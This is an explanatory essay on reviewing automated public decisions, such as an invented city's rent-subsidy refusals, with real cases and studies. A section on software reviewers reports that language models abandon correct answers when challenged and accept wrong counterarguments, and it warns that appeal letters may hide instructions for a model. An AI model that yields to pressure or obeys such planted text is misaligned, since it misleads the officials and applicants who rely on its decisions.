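In clear-error review, an appellate court decides whether the trial judge's account of the evidence is plausible. A score of 0.42 comes with no account, so a reviewer can't apply that test to it. Due process often entitles people to review by an impartial decision-maker, and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* similarly argues that an algorithm can't be properly reviewed if nobody can understand how it works.

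A deferential standard also makes it easy for reviewers to avoid work. Justice Powell worried in Anderson's case that overburdened appeal courts might cite the clear-error rule and skip a full reading of the record. The risk is greater with software because people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A reviewer told to defer may therefore defer more than the standard requires.

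A court can indirectly defer to software when an official signs the decision. *Decisions made by AI* (Falco 2025) describes a 2023 Canadian case in which an immigration officer had refused a work permit with the help of a program called Chinook. The applicant said that Chinook was a form of AI and asked how it had affected the decision. The court called the program's use irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. If the officer did little more than adopt what the program showed, the court was giving the program the deference owed to the officer.

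American courts have faced a similar problem with trial judges who let the winning side write their findings. In Anderson's case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that even findings a judge adopts word for word are reviewed only for clear error. But it stressed that this judge had first set out the essential findings, let the city respond to Anderson's draft, and issued a text that differed considerably from it. A reviewer of an AI-assisted decision could look for the same signs, and give the official's view weight only where the record shows that the official did their own work.

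*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that courts defer to an agency that has audited and documented its AI as the law requires, and be more sceptical of one that hasn't. This gives agencies a reason to test their systems, and it works well for predictions like the X-ray reading, where a good audit can show that software outperforms the people who would review it. If a deployer has no such evidence, its predictions should get no weight.

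An audit provides much less information about one person's file. The invented city's software could pass with an error rate of 2 percent and still have counted the woman's settlement as income. An audit can even give reviewers reason to defer less to the software. If auditors found that the module counts every deposit as income, reviewers should stop trusting its figure for anyone with an unusual payment.

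A designer can get most of the benefit of deference without asking reviewers to presume that the software is right. The weak reviewer in the invented city did better under a strict standard because it ruled out hunches. Requiring reviewers to name the document or rule that settles each case would also rule out hunches, and it would stop them from granting appeals unread. In the woman's case, the reviewer would cite the March statement and the words "regular monthly income", and would give no weight to the module's figure of 2,900.

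## Choosing the reviewer

A reviewer can cite the woman's March statement only if they have time to look for it, know what "regular monthly income" means, and won't get into trouble for granting the subsidy. Many deployers have no reviewer who meets these conditions, and some have no reviewer at all.

### Uber's missing reviewer

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily suspended the accounts of European drivers for suspected fraud and permanently suspended those of drivers with persistently low customer ratings, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*.

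CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, reports that the French human rights league complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch regulator investigated with CNIL's help because Uber's main European office is in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that Uber's suspensions of drivers were automated decisions under the GDPR because no person had taken part in them, and that they significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money while suspended. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that the fine is the second largest under the GDPR. Uber said it would appeal, and that its policies include human review. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) quotes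 Uber's objection that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

This case was fairly easy because Uber had no reviewer whose work the regulator needed to assess. An Amsterdam appeal court faced a harder one in 2023, when Uber argued that its staff had checked the fraud findings against several drivers before closing their accounts. The court decided that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated. So a decision can count as automated even when an employee is involved, and a deployer needs to know what the employee has to do.

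### Four things an appeal judge has

Appeal judges are different people from the trial judge, they can change the result, they have time to read the case, and the trial judge has no power over them. A city can set each of these as a requirement for its reviewer, although the first needs some adjustment.

American federal law bars judges from hearing an appeal in a case they tried. The same rule would not help the woman in the invented city, because no official decided her application. It would disqualify nobody, not even the manager who bought the software. The city should exclude anyone who wrote, configured, tested or approved the software, and anyone whose targets depend on the money it saves.

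A reviewer with the power to change the result can start the payment without asking the department that refused it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example of oversight without this power. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

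If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the city's 520 appeals a year need 390 hours, about a quarter of one official's working time. If chatbots push the number up to 2,060 and the city doesn't add staff, each appeal gets about 11 minutes, hardly enough to ask for a March statement and read it.

Distance will be the hardest requirement for a city to copy. Federal judges keep their jobs for life, and Congress can't cut their pay. A housing official has a boss who may not want the subsidy budget to run out early. The EDPS notes that people also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. The city could have the reviewer report to its auditor or legal office rather than to the housing department. It should also require the same paperwork whichever way the reviewer decides. If reversing a refusal takes a two-page memo and a director's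 signature while upholding it takes one click, most tired reviewers will uphold it.

### What the legal tests ask of a reviewer

The table compares four descriptions of a real reviewer. California's test decides whether a business's original decision had enough human involvement to fall outside the state's rules. Colorado's act and draft rules describe the person who reviews a decision after a complaint. The EDPS's May 2026 checklist covers people who supervise a system as it runs, and EU institutions can use it to assess themselves.

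| Requirement | California's test | Colorado's act | Colorado's August draft | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the software | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Must have enough information on its intended use, limits and main factors | Adds training on the information the software considers | Compulsory training, including known failures |
| Looks at the evidence | Must analyse the output and other relevant information | Must consider relevant primary evidence | Adds enough subject knowledge to understand the evidence | Must be able to trace each decision to its grounds |
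| Can change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes, free from steering by upper management and from retaliation | Yes, and can halt the whole system |
| Is not the first decision-maker | Not required | Not required | Required where feasible, and not that person's subordinate | Two or more independent overseers for high-stakes decisions |
| Has enough time | Not required | Not required | Not required, though the review must finish within 45 days | Maximum workload for each shift |
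| Works without AI help | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |

California's test is the least demanding. An official who knows what the software's figure means, glances at the bank statement and has the authority to disagree would probably pass, even with 200 other files to clear that day. The test does cover whether the reviewer analysed the information, but a business will find it much easier to document authority and training than analysis.

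Colorado's adopted rules are more demanding about the original decision, because they also take into account how much time the person had. Staney describes the rules' own example, in which a hiring manager who interviews every candidate and reads their work samples can probably rebut the presumption that the software mattered, even after seeing the AI scores, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't. The person who hears the complaint needs time just as much, so it is odd that the state considers it only for the original decision.

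Business groups think the rules on reviewers go too far. Crenshaw, commenting on the October draft for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that the statute requires only a trained individual with the authority to override, and that the draft's Rule 8.7 was more prescriptive. The statute requires more than Crenshaw says. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a law firm's summary, also lists primary evidence, access to information about the system, and a reviewer who does not default to its output. But Crenshaw has a point about independence, which the summary does not list. The best defence of the rule is that reviewers are unlikely to use their authority to override if their managers punish them for it.

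EPIC makes the opposite complaint, that the draft lets deployers avoid responsibility, and the words "whenever feasible" in the August version seem to support it. A landlord with two employees may have no independent reviewer, but a company with 5,000 could claim the same unless someone asks for proof. A better rule would let the small landlord send the case to an outside reviewer, perhaps one that several landlords share.

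How Colorado will apply this will not be clear soon. Staney reports that a court order has paused enforcement of the act until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

The EDPS checklist is the only one of the four with ways to detect a reviewer who has stopped paying attention. It suggests planting simulated errors, testing people's decisions without the software, tracking how often they override it, and rotating them between tasks so that they don't get used to clicking through. Colorado also accepts past disagreement with the software as evidence that people were really deciding. Override rates are weak evidence by themselves, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would rarely override it, and a careless one could override it at random. Planted errors are more informative because the organisation knows the right answer.

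The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to make up for a faulty system. Under its checklist, an organisation shouldn't put a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly into production until it has fixed the problem. The invented city's software wrongly refuses 600 households a year, so by that standard the city should repair the income module before it puts much effort into recruiting reviewers.

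### What seeing the software's answer does to a reviewer

Training and authority don't remove automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

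A reviewer who only has to add up three deposits would presumably do better than one reading a mammogram, which takes judgment. The risk for the city is that the reviewer checks the sum but never asks whether the 500 should have been counted.

The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the automated decision seems to matter. In two experiments published in 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether defendants in a simulated trial were guilty, with help from what the volunteers believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made the volunteers less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own judgment. These results may not carry over to benefits officials, but having reviewers judge a case before they see the automated decision is easy enough to adopt anyway.

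The city could split the review into two steps. In the first, the reviewer sees the bank statements, the policy and the woman's explanation, and writes down her income. The system shows the software's figure and its treatment of each deposit only after that. If the two figures differ, the reviewer finds the deposit that accounts for the gap and decides which figure is right. The reviewer still gets the information about the software that Colorado's act requires, just later. The reviewer will also know from the start that the software refused her, because nobody appeals an approval. The city could partly disguise this by mixing in approved applications, which it needs to sample in any case.

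Showing the reviewer the software's confidence score could backfire, because a wrong refusal with "98 percent" beside it is harder to overturn. The EDPS checklist recommends displaying such scores so that people know when to doubt an output, but the income module would have reported high confidence in the 500. If the city shows a score at all, it should do so in the second step.

Police in Durham, in the north of England, show what can happen without such steps. From 2017 they used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the tool. Where people rely that heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the deployer should presume that the system is deciding by itself.

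### Whether people think a review is fair

Researchers have also asked people which kinds of review seem fair, but the answers aren't evidence of accuracy. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a scenario about a loan application and varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. People rated the procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision, and explanations made them feel more fairly informed by the lender. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

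In 2022, Lyons and colleagues, who described Australia's review system, tested more directly what people want from a review. In their conjoint study, people chose repeatedly between invented review processes that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took, so that the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Some of their reasons had little to do with accuracy. They considered a process fair if it was more likely to end in their favour, and they cared about dignity and about having someone understand their situation.

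The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Yurrita and colleagues varied whether a person oversaw the decision, while Lyons and colleagues asked who should hear the challenge. People may care much more about who reads their challenge than about an overseeing official they will never meet. Both studies used hypothetical decisions, and someone who has lost a rent subsidy might feel differently.

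Neither study measured whether the reviewer reached the right answer. The weak reviewer in the last set of figures, who corrected 108 errors and created 136, could still get high ratings from applicants by being friendly and quick. That would be worse than an obviously useless review, since a household that feels fairly treated is less likely to take a wrong refusal to a tribunal. The city should use its test cases to measure accuracy and its surveys to improve things such as the form, the waiting time and the tone of the letters. It should survey people who lost as well as people who won.

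### Software as the reviewer

The law often prevents cities from giving the reviewer's job to a language model, though a city with 2,060 appeals and one part-time official will be tempted to do so. The UK's rules and Article 22(3) of the GDPR provide for human intervention, and the EU doesn't let platforms decide complaints by software alone. According to Staney, Colorado's adopted rules go further and state that AI "may not assist" in the review.

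Agencies have tried to address the staffing problem by having a model assist the reviewer. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency hired Google to build a system that would analyze transcripts of appeal hearings and recommend decisions to the referees. The agency hoped to cut the time referees spent writing rulings from hours to minutes. Much of that saving depends on referees not redoing the work themselves, and automation bias does the most harm when they don't.

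Language models make poor appeal judges unless the designer takes precautions, partly because different models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Choosing a second model from another company therefore helps less than it might seem to.

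Models also tend to give way when challenged. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer questions and then challenged them with something like "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time and became less accurate on average. Newer models may be firmer, but every appeal is a challenge, and a model that gives way under pressure would favor whoever pushes hardest. In 2025, Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept a user's wrong counterargument when it arrived as a reply in a conversation than when they saw both arguments at once and had to choose. To try to reduce this, a city testing a model should put the refusal and the objection side by side in a fresh session, without telling the model which came first. It should also expect some letters to contain hidden instructions for the model.

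### When both systems read the same record

Even a perfect second model, with none of the first system's habits, fails if it starts from the first system's mistake. Suppose the invented city buys a model to review appeals and gives it the recorded income and the rules. In the woman's case, it correctly finds that 2,900 is more than 2,500 and confirms the refusal. Ten models from ten companies would do the same, and so would an official who looked only at the recorded income.

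Suppose that in 120 of the 180 wrong refusals that people appeal in a year, the recorded income is wrong, as in the woman's case. In the other 60, the income is right but the software made a different mistake, such as applying last year's limit. Suppose also that the second model detects 90 percent of the errors that can be detected from the material it is given. All the figures are invented.

| What the second model reads | Wrong incomes found (of 120) | Other mistakes found (of 60) | Total found (of 180) |
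|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded income | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| The bank statements and the applicant's evidence | 108 | 54 | 162 |

If the vendor had tested the model on files with correct incomes, it could truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy in both rows. The city would catch 30 percent of the wrong refusals in one row and 90 percent in the other. The official who reverses 80 percent of the wrong refusals by reading payslips would catch 144.

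A second model is an independent check if it gets its facts from somewhere other than the first system's output, doesn't see the first system's answer before giving its own, and tends to be wrong about different cases. The deployer can settle the last point only by testing. It should take refusals it already knows are wrong, for instance from its random sample, and count how many the second model catches. Measuring overall accuracy is not enough, because a model that confirmed all 4,000 of the city's refusals would be right 85 percent of the time and never catch an error.

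Someone other than the vendor of the first system should run this test. If the same company sells both systems, a high rate of disagreement between them is bad publicity for one of its own products.

A model may be most useful for checking the refusals that nobody appeals. The invented city has 3,480 of these, of which 420 are wrong. Suppose a model checks the bank statements and flags half of the wrong refusals and 5 percent of the right ones. An official would then review 363 files, of which 210, or 58 percent, would be wrong refusals, compared with 12 percent in a random sample. The official would still decide every case, and no applicant would lose a human review, because none of these people asked for one. Colorado's ban applies to the review that a person requests, so it shouldn't prevent this. The city would still need its random sample to estimate its error rate, since the flagged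 files aren't typical.

Colorado's ban is sensible for a reviewer who would otherwise read the model's recommendation first. Read strictly, it might also stop a reviewer from using a model to find one payment in a 300-page file and then reading the page themselves, which seems a pity. The danger comes from seeing a proposed answer, so a rule could prohibit only that.

### One reviewer or three

Appeal courts in the United States normally use three judges. The EDPS checklist also calls for more than one person to check high-stakes decisions independently, with a documented way to break ties and a record of how often the reviewers disagree.

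A city could have two officials review each appeal separately and bring in a third only when they differ. The table gives the results for the 520 appeals in the invented city, using the better reviewer and the weak one. The better reviewer reverses 80 percent of wrong refusals and 10 percent of right ones, and the weak one reverses 60 percent and 40 percent. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

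| Who decides | Reviews | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong grants | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One better reviewer | 520 | 144 | 34 | 490 |
| Two better reviewers, third if they differ | 1,159 | 161 | 10 | 449 |
| One weak reviewer | 520 | 108 | 136 | 628 |
| Two weak reviewers, third if they differ | 1,290 | 117 | 120 | 603 |

With good reviewers, the panel removes one error for about every 16 extra reviews, compared with 116 when an official checks every refusal. But most of the gain comes from preventing wrong grants, and only 17 more households get a subsidy they qualify for. A city that cares mainly about those households would probably do better to spend the money on a clearer refusal letter, so that more of them appeal. A panel of weak reviewers does better than a single weak reviewer but still creates slightly more errors than it corrects, and training one of them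 properly would be cheaper.

The assumption that the officials' mistakes are unrelated is optimistic. Three officials who all see 2,900 on the first page will probably agree, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. The two officials should work from the original documents and write down their answers before they talk. Otherwise the junior one may just follow the senior one, and the city will have paid two people for one opinion.

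For most rent subsidies, then, one trained reviewer with the bank statements is enough. A panel makes more sense when the question requires judgment, such as whether to waive the income limit for hardship, and when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as a decision that leads to an eviction. A panel is slower as well as more expensive. The woman has to wait for her subsidy until all three officials are free, so the city should set the panel the same deadline as a single reviewer.

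## Applying one ruling to other cases

Suppose the reviewer reads the woman's March statement, decides that a single insurance payment is not "regular monthly income", and grants the subsidy. That night the income module counts another applicant's insurance payment as regular income and sends out the same wrong refusal. An official could read the ruling and stop making the mistake, but the software will repeat it until someone changes its code, data or instructions. The city has to arrange that change for one successful appeal to help anyone else.

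### How a ruling binds later courts

Only a ruling's holding binds other judges. The holding is the court's answer to a legal question it had to settle to decide the case. In the woman's case, the holding would be that a one-off payment does not count towards the limit on regular monthly income. The finding that her insurer paid only once applies only to her case.

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges follow earlier holdings when the facts are similar, a doctrine called stare decisis. Which judges must follow a holding depends on the court that issued it. For example, the Eleventh Circuit's test for what counts as a vessel bound trial judges in Miami but not in San Francisco. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), which tests how well language models can identify how later courts have treated a ruling, describes how a ruling loses force. A higher court can overrule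 it. A later judge can criticise its reasoning, or distinguish it by explaining why it does not apply to the new facts.

Lawyers argue mostly about whether the facts are similar enough. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) uses a strict rule from the philosopher John Horty, which compares the factors on each side. A new case should come out like the old one if it has every factor that supported the old result and no additional factor against that result. So if the city accepted one applicant's word that a payment was one-off, it must also accept the word of an applicant who also has a letter from the insurer. The rule leaves many cases undecided, but a computer can check whether rulings follow it. The paper gives an example of two contradictory rulings, in which a defendant loses one case and a defendant with a weaker position wins another, so a later case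 can fall under both. A city with several reviewers could run this check on its own rulings.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines a significant distinction between cases as a difference that one side can emphasise and the other can't play down. An applicant who gets a monthly disability benefit from an insurer differs from the woman in this way, so her ruling doesn't help them. An applicant whose one-off payment was 700 instead of 500 can still rely on it.

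### 210 successful appeals and no change

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that looked like the crest of the national police, with three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta, Facebook's owner, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules, and software removes posts that match them. Someone had put this cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations by mistake, although Meta required two reviewers to agree first. In January 2022 the software removed the post.

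The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the body that hears appeals against Meta, reports that 215 users appealed removals of the image and 210 won. The image still stayed in Meta's bank of images for automatic removal. The successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team, but a month later nobody had acted on it. The user who took the case to the Board had lost an earlier appeal to Meta because its reviewer decided that the post broke a different rule. After the Board chose the case, Meta restored the post, reversed all the remaining removals and cancelled the related penalties.

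These appeals corrected individual errors well, but nobody had made sure that the results were used to update the image bank. Stewart recommends published standards and a system of precedent wherever reviewers have unlimited discretion, but Meta's reviewers mostly agreed with each other. Meta instead needed a person with the authority to remove the image from the bank and a deadline for doing so.

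Meta wrote in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses removals of a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals so that people can check the group again. Meta refused to publish error rates for its image banks, arguing that later steps in the process catch some of the errors. This argument is weak here, because the later steps failed for the one user whose appeal the Board examined and didn't fix the bank for anyone.

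### Five ways to make a ruling bind

| What the city changes | In the woman's case | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in the code, or its threshold | The module stops counting one-off payments | Results change for people the ruling didn't concern |
| The data source | The bank corrects a payment that it labelled as salary by mistake | The software refuses the same person again after the next data update |
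| The test set | Every new version must approve her application before release | All the tests pass, but people keep winning appeals on the same ground |
| The past rulings that a language model reads | The model sees her ruling beside the next similar application | Changing only the recorded result of a past case changes new decisions |
| The model itself, by retraining | Her corrected case joins the training data | The new model gets earlier rulings wrong |

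For the income module, changing the code is the surest method. Changing the policy alone would do nothing, since the policy already covered only regular income and the module ignored that restriction. Raising the threshold to 2,900 would be quicker but wrong, because it would let in the woman and also every household with a regular income of 2,900.

Correcting data usually helps one person, and the correction lasts only if the city corrects the source. If an official fixes the label only in the city's own copy, the next import from the bank will bring the mistake back.

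Once a fault is repaired, a test set stops it from returning when someone updates the software. Her case alone is too narrow a test, because a module that ignored every payment from an insurer would pass it but would also ignore monthly disability benefits. The city should add similar cases, such as a tax refund and the sale of a car, which shouldn't count, and a monthly benefit, which should. If a court later overrules the reviewer, the city has to change the tests too, or every new version will have to follow the old rule to pass.

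Retraining is the least predictable method. One corrected case among several hundred thousand will hardly change a model, and giving that case much more weight may change unrelated decisions. Suppose the city has 40 rulings in its test set, and a retrained model gets the newest right but three older ones wrong. The city shouldn't release that model, and without the test set it wouldn't have known about the three errors. When a ruling is about what a rule means, it is safer to apply the ruling in ordinary code before the income reaches the model.

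### Showing past rulings to a language model

A system can also search past rulings for similar cases and put them in a language model's prompt beside the written policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how such cases affect a model's decisions in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy and Apple's warranty, and wrote 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then showed the model each request beside three near-copies with recorded decisions. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 39 percentage points.

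In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved it three times out of six. Yao and colleagues then showed DeepSeek three weaker claims, including one from a guest who complained three weeks after leaving. DeepSeek never approved the request when the record showed that those claims had failed, and approved it every time when the record showed that they had succeeded.

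Horty's rule supports the approvals, because if weaker claims succeeded, this one should too. But the recorded approvals were wrong, and the model repeated the mistake, just as trial judges had to repeat the Eleventh Circuit's mistake about vessels. The denials are harder to defend. Turning away someone who complained three weeks late gives a city or company no reason to turn away someone who complained on the first day, and a judge would distinguish the two cases. Across all 65 requests, weaker claims with correctly recorded denials cut DeepSeek's approval rate from 51.5 to 32.1 percent, so accurate rulings can still produce wrong refusals.

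Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, while the larger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no tendency to. This protects the larger models from errors in the record, but it also means a city can't bind them to a ruling just by including it in the prompt. Ignoring past decisions was arguably correct, because the models had been told to decide by the written criteria. A city would have to tell its model that rulings are binding and then test whether it follows them.

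Every Claude and GPT model reacted to the facts of past cases. When past claims were shown without decisions, approval was 13 to 41 points less likely after strong claims than after weak ones, depending on the model and the set of cases. DeepSeek called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience, which is how it looks compared with another guest's lack of running water.

Warning a model about past decisions only partly reduces their influence. When Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 39 points to 22. The effect was 25 points when a keyword search chose the cases, which is closer to how a real system would work.

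The store also has to exclude rulings that no longer hold. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of U.S. Supreme Court opinions that overruled earlier cases and asked which cases those were. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 73 percent of the 236 questions completely right. Models sometimes listed only one of two overruled cases, a case the opinion merely mentioned, or a case that wasn't in the opinion at all. Current models are probably better, but the city doesn't need to depend on them. Legal publishers employ editors to track which rulings still stand, and a city with a few dozen rulings can mark each one as in force or withdrawn and search only those in force.

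It would probably be better still to turn each ruling into a sentence in the policy, such as "A payment that will not recur is not regular income." The model would then get the holding without the facts of the old case, which seem to cause much of the trouble.

### Ninety refusals from one mistake

Suppose that 90 of the invented city's 600 wrong refusals each year come from counting one-off payments as monthly income. If 30 percent of those households appeal and the other 63 do not, separate appeals can correct at most 27 of the refusals, and the usual reviewer corrects about 22.

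After the first ruling, the city can look for other households refused for the same reason. The log records how the software used each deposit, so the city can redo the calculation for every refused household, leaving out deposits that look like one-offs. Suppose this brings 130 households under the limit, of which 90 really had a one-off payment and 40 had a recurring one, such as the monthly disability benefit. An official can usually tell them apart by checking the next month's deposits.

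| Route | Files an official reads | Households with this error reached |
|---|---|---|
| Separate appeals | 27 | 27 |
| Log search after the first ruling | 130 | 90 |
| Review of every refusal | 4,000 | 90 |

If the official gets all 130 right, the number of qualifying households without a subsidy falls from 456 to 388. The search takes so little work because, as Stewart points out, software makes identical decisions across thousands of cases, which leaves a pattern that someone can check. Ninety officials would each have made slightly different mistakes, which would be harder to find.

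The wording of the ruling affects how many people the search finds. If the reviewer writes only that "the applicant's insurance settlement is not income", the city may search for insurance settlements and miss the tax refunds. The reviewer should state the general reason, that the policy covers only recurring income, and let the software's maintainers find everything that reason applies to.

If the ruling comes after two months and the city fixes the module at once, about 15 households will have been wrongly refused that year, and the other 75 will get the right answer the first time. A circuit breaker like Meta's would have a similar effect. With about 22 successful appeals a year on this ground, a breaker that trips after three would do so within about two months. An official would then decide every case that depended on a one-off payment until someone fixed the code.

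Households refused in earlier years are harder to reach, and a city can't find them if it deletes its records as soon as the appeal deadline passes. Correcting old refusals is a good reason to keep records with names for longer than appeals alone require.

### Whether closed cases should stay closed

When a court corrects a legal mistake, it doesn't search its archives for other cases with the same mistake. The new precedent governs open and later cases, but a person who didn't appeal usually gets nothing from someone else's victory. In the 1970s, shoppers brought seven lawsuits accusing department stores in northern California of fixing the price of women's clothing, and the trial court dismissed them all. Five groups appealed, and the court of appeals revived their cases. The other two filed new lawsuits instead. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court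 held that the dismissals of those two groups' original cases still stood, even if they rested on a legal mistake.

Benefits agencies are more flexible, though not always on this point. The US Social Security Administration can reopen a disability insurance decision within a year for any reason and within four years for good cause, but under its rules a new interpretation of the law is not good cause by itself. Automatically correcting the 90 refusals would therefore go further than precedent and some agencies do.

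Finality lets the winner rely on the result, avoids retrying cases on evidence that has got worse with age, and keeps courts from being overwhelmed by thousands of old disputes reopened after every change in the law. Some people also feel that those who accept a decision shouldn't benefit from the efforts of those who fought it.

These interests are weak for a refused rent subsidy. No opposing party has relied on the refusal, the log still holds the evidence, and reviewing 130 files would take a few weeks. The households that didn't appeal were told only that their income was too high, so it would be unfair to treat their silence as consent. The city does have an interest in its budget, since a year's arrears for 90 households would cost 324,000 if the average subsidy is 300 a month. But the city owed them that money, and it could make the cost predictable by announcing in advance a fixed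 limit on how far back it will pay.

Finality deserves more weight when someone else now has what the person wrongly lost. An employer can't take a job away from the person who got it, and a hospital can't take back a kidney. If the city can help only 1,000 households, it could offer a wrongly refused family the next free place. Finality should also protect people when a ruling goes against them. If a reviewer decides that the city should have been counting some kind of income, the city should count it only in new applications.

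### Specialised bodies and grouped appeals

American patent appeals go to one specialised court, whose judges tend to know more about science and patents than other appeal judges do. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for software, with one team hearing all appeals about the same algorithm or the same kind of decision. The team would get better at recognising that system's faults, and could work out general principles for developers, much as courts do through precedent. The boards that approve medical research already build up informal precedents by reviewing many similar studies.

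If many hospitals use the same model, each may see too few appeals to notice a pattern. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the hospitals could all send appeals to an outside body, regulated somewhat like an auditor. They note that hospitals may need to adjust a model to their own patients, that the law may not let them share records, and that outside review might expose them to more lawsuits. As a compromise, each hospital could follow the same procedure and report what happens in its appeals.

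Cities could apply one ruling to other cases more easily. If thirty cities buy the same income module, one ruling that it mishandles one-off payments exposes the fault in all thirty. The purchase contract could require the vendor to tell every customer about the fault within a set time.

Cohen and colleagues also propose hearing similar appeals together, as American courts do when many customers accuse a car-rental company of charging the same hidden fee. Their best example is a hospital algorithm that used past costs to estimate patients' needs, because its bias against Black patients can't be seen in any single file. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in 2019 that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

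Cohen and colleagues expect the bias to become obvious once reviewers see enough such appeals together. That seems optimistic, because many patients never learn that they have a score, and a reviewer needs to compare the appellants with equally ill white patients, who had less reason to appeal, to find the bias. A specialised body should therefore be able to examine unappealed cases too, including a random sample.

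Another way round the problem is to let groups bring challenges. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri observe that recent US and EU laws increasingly involve affected groups in governing AI, and they call for a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, a patients' organisation could demand the comparison without first finding a patient willing to appeal, and a tenants' union could challenge the income module on behalf of all 90 households.

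### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020, is a practical test of whether a small body can set precedent for a system that makes millions of decisions. The Board's 2023 charter requires Meta to carry out its ruling on the post in dispute unless doing so would break the law. In later cases with similar facts, the Board treats its past decisions as "highly persuasive" but not binding.

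For other people's posts, the charter only requires Meta to analyse whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to "identical content with parallel context". Meta's example is users who share the same image with the same sentiment. Meta also admits that its systems miss similar posts that aren't close enough to match. A rent-subsidy office can find similar cases more easily, because a deposit has a date, an amount and a source, and the office doesn't have to interpret the applicant's tone.

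The Oversight Board chooses cases likely to guide future decisions. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one of those decisions were summary decisions, which the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page describes as cases where Meta changed its mind after the Board had selected them. Hardly any user will get a mistake corrected by the Board, so its value has to come from how its decisions affect everyone else.

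Most of that effect comes through recommendations, which Meta must answer within 60 days but may reject. By August 2025 the Board had made 317. Meta had published evidence of carrying out 60 of them fully and 47 partly, about a third of the total. It reported progress on another 89. For another 47, it reported that the work was done or was something it already did, but published no proof. It declined 46 and omitted or reframed 26. The Board's headline figure of 74 percent includes work in progress, but its report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, states that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. The report's own earlier table doesn't support that claim.

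Some recommendations did have large effects. Meta used to remove more posts over the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", than over any other single word. After Meta took the Board's advice and loosened the rule, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent. The Board also decided that an Iranian protest slogan against Ayatollah Khamenei was political rhetoric and not a threat. Meta allowed the slogan during the protests, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 percent on the accounts the Board measured. In both cases Meta changed the rule that its reviewers and software applied, which helped people who had never heard of the Board.

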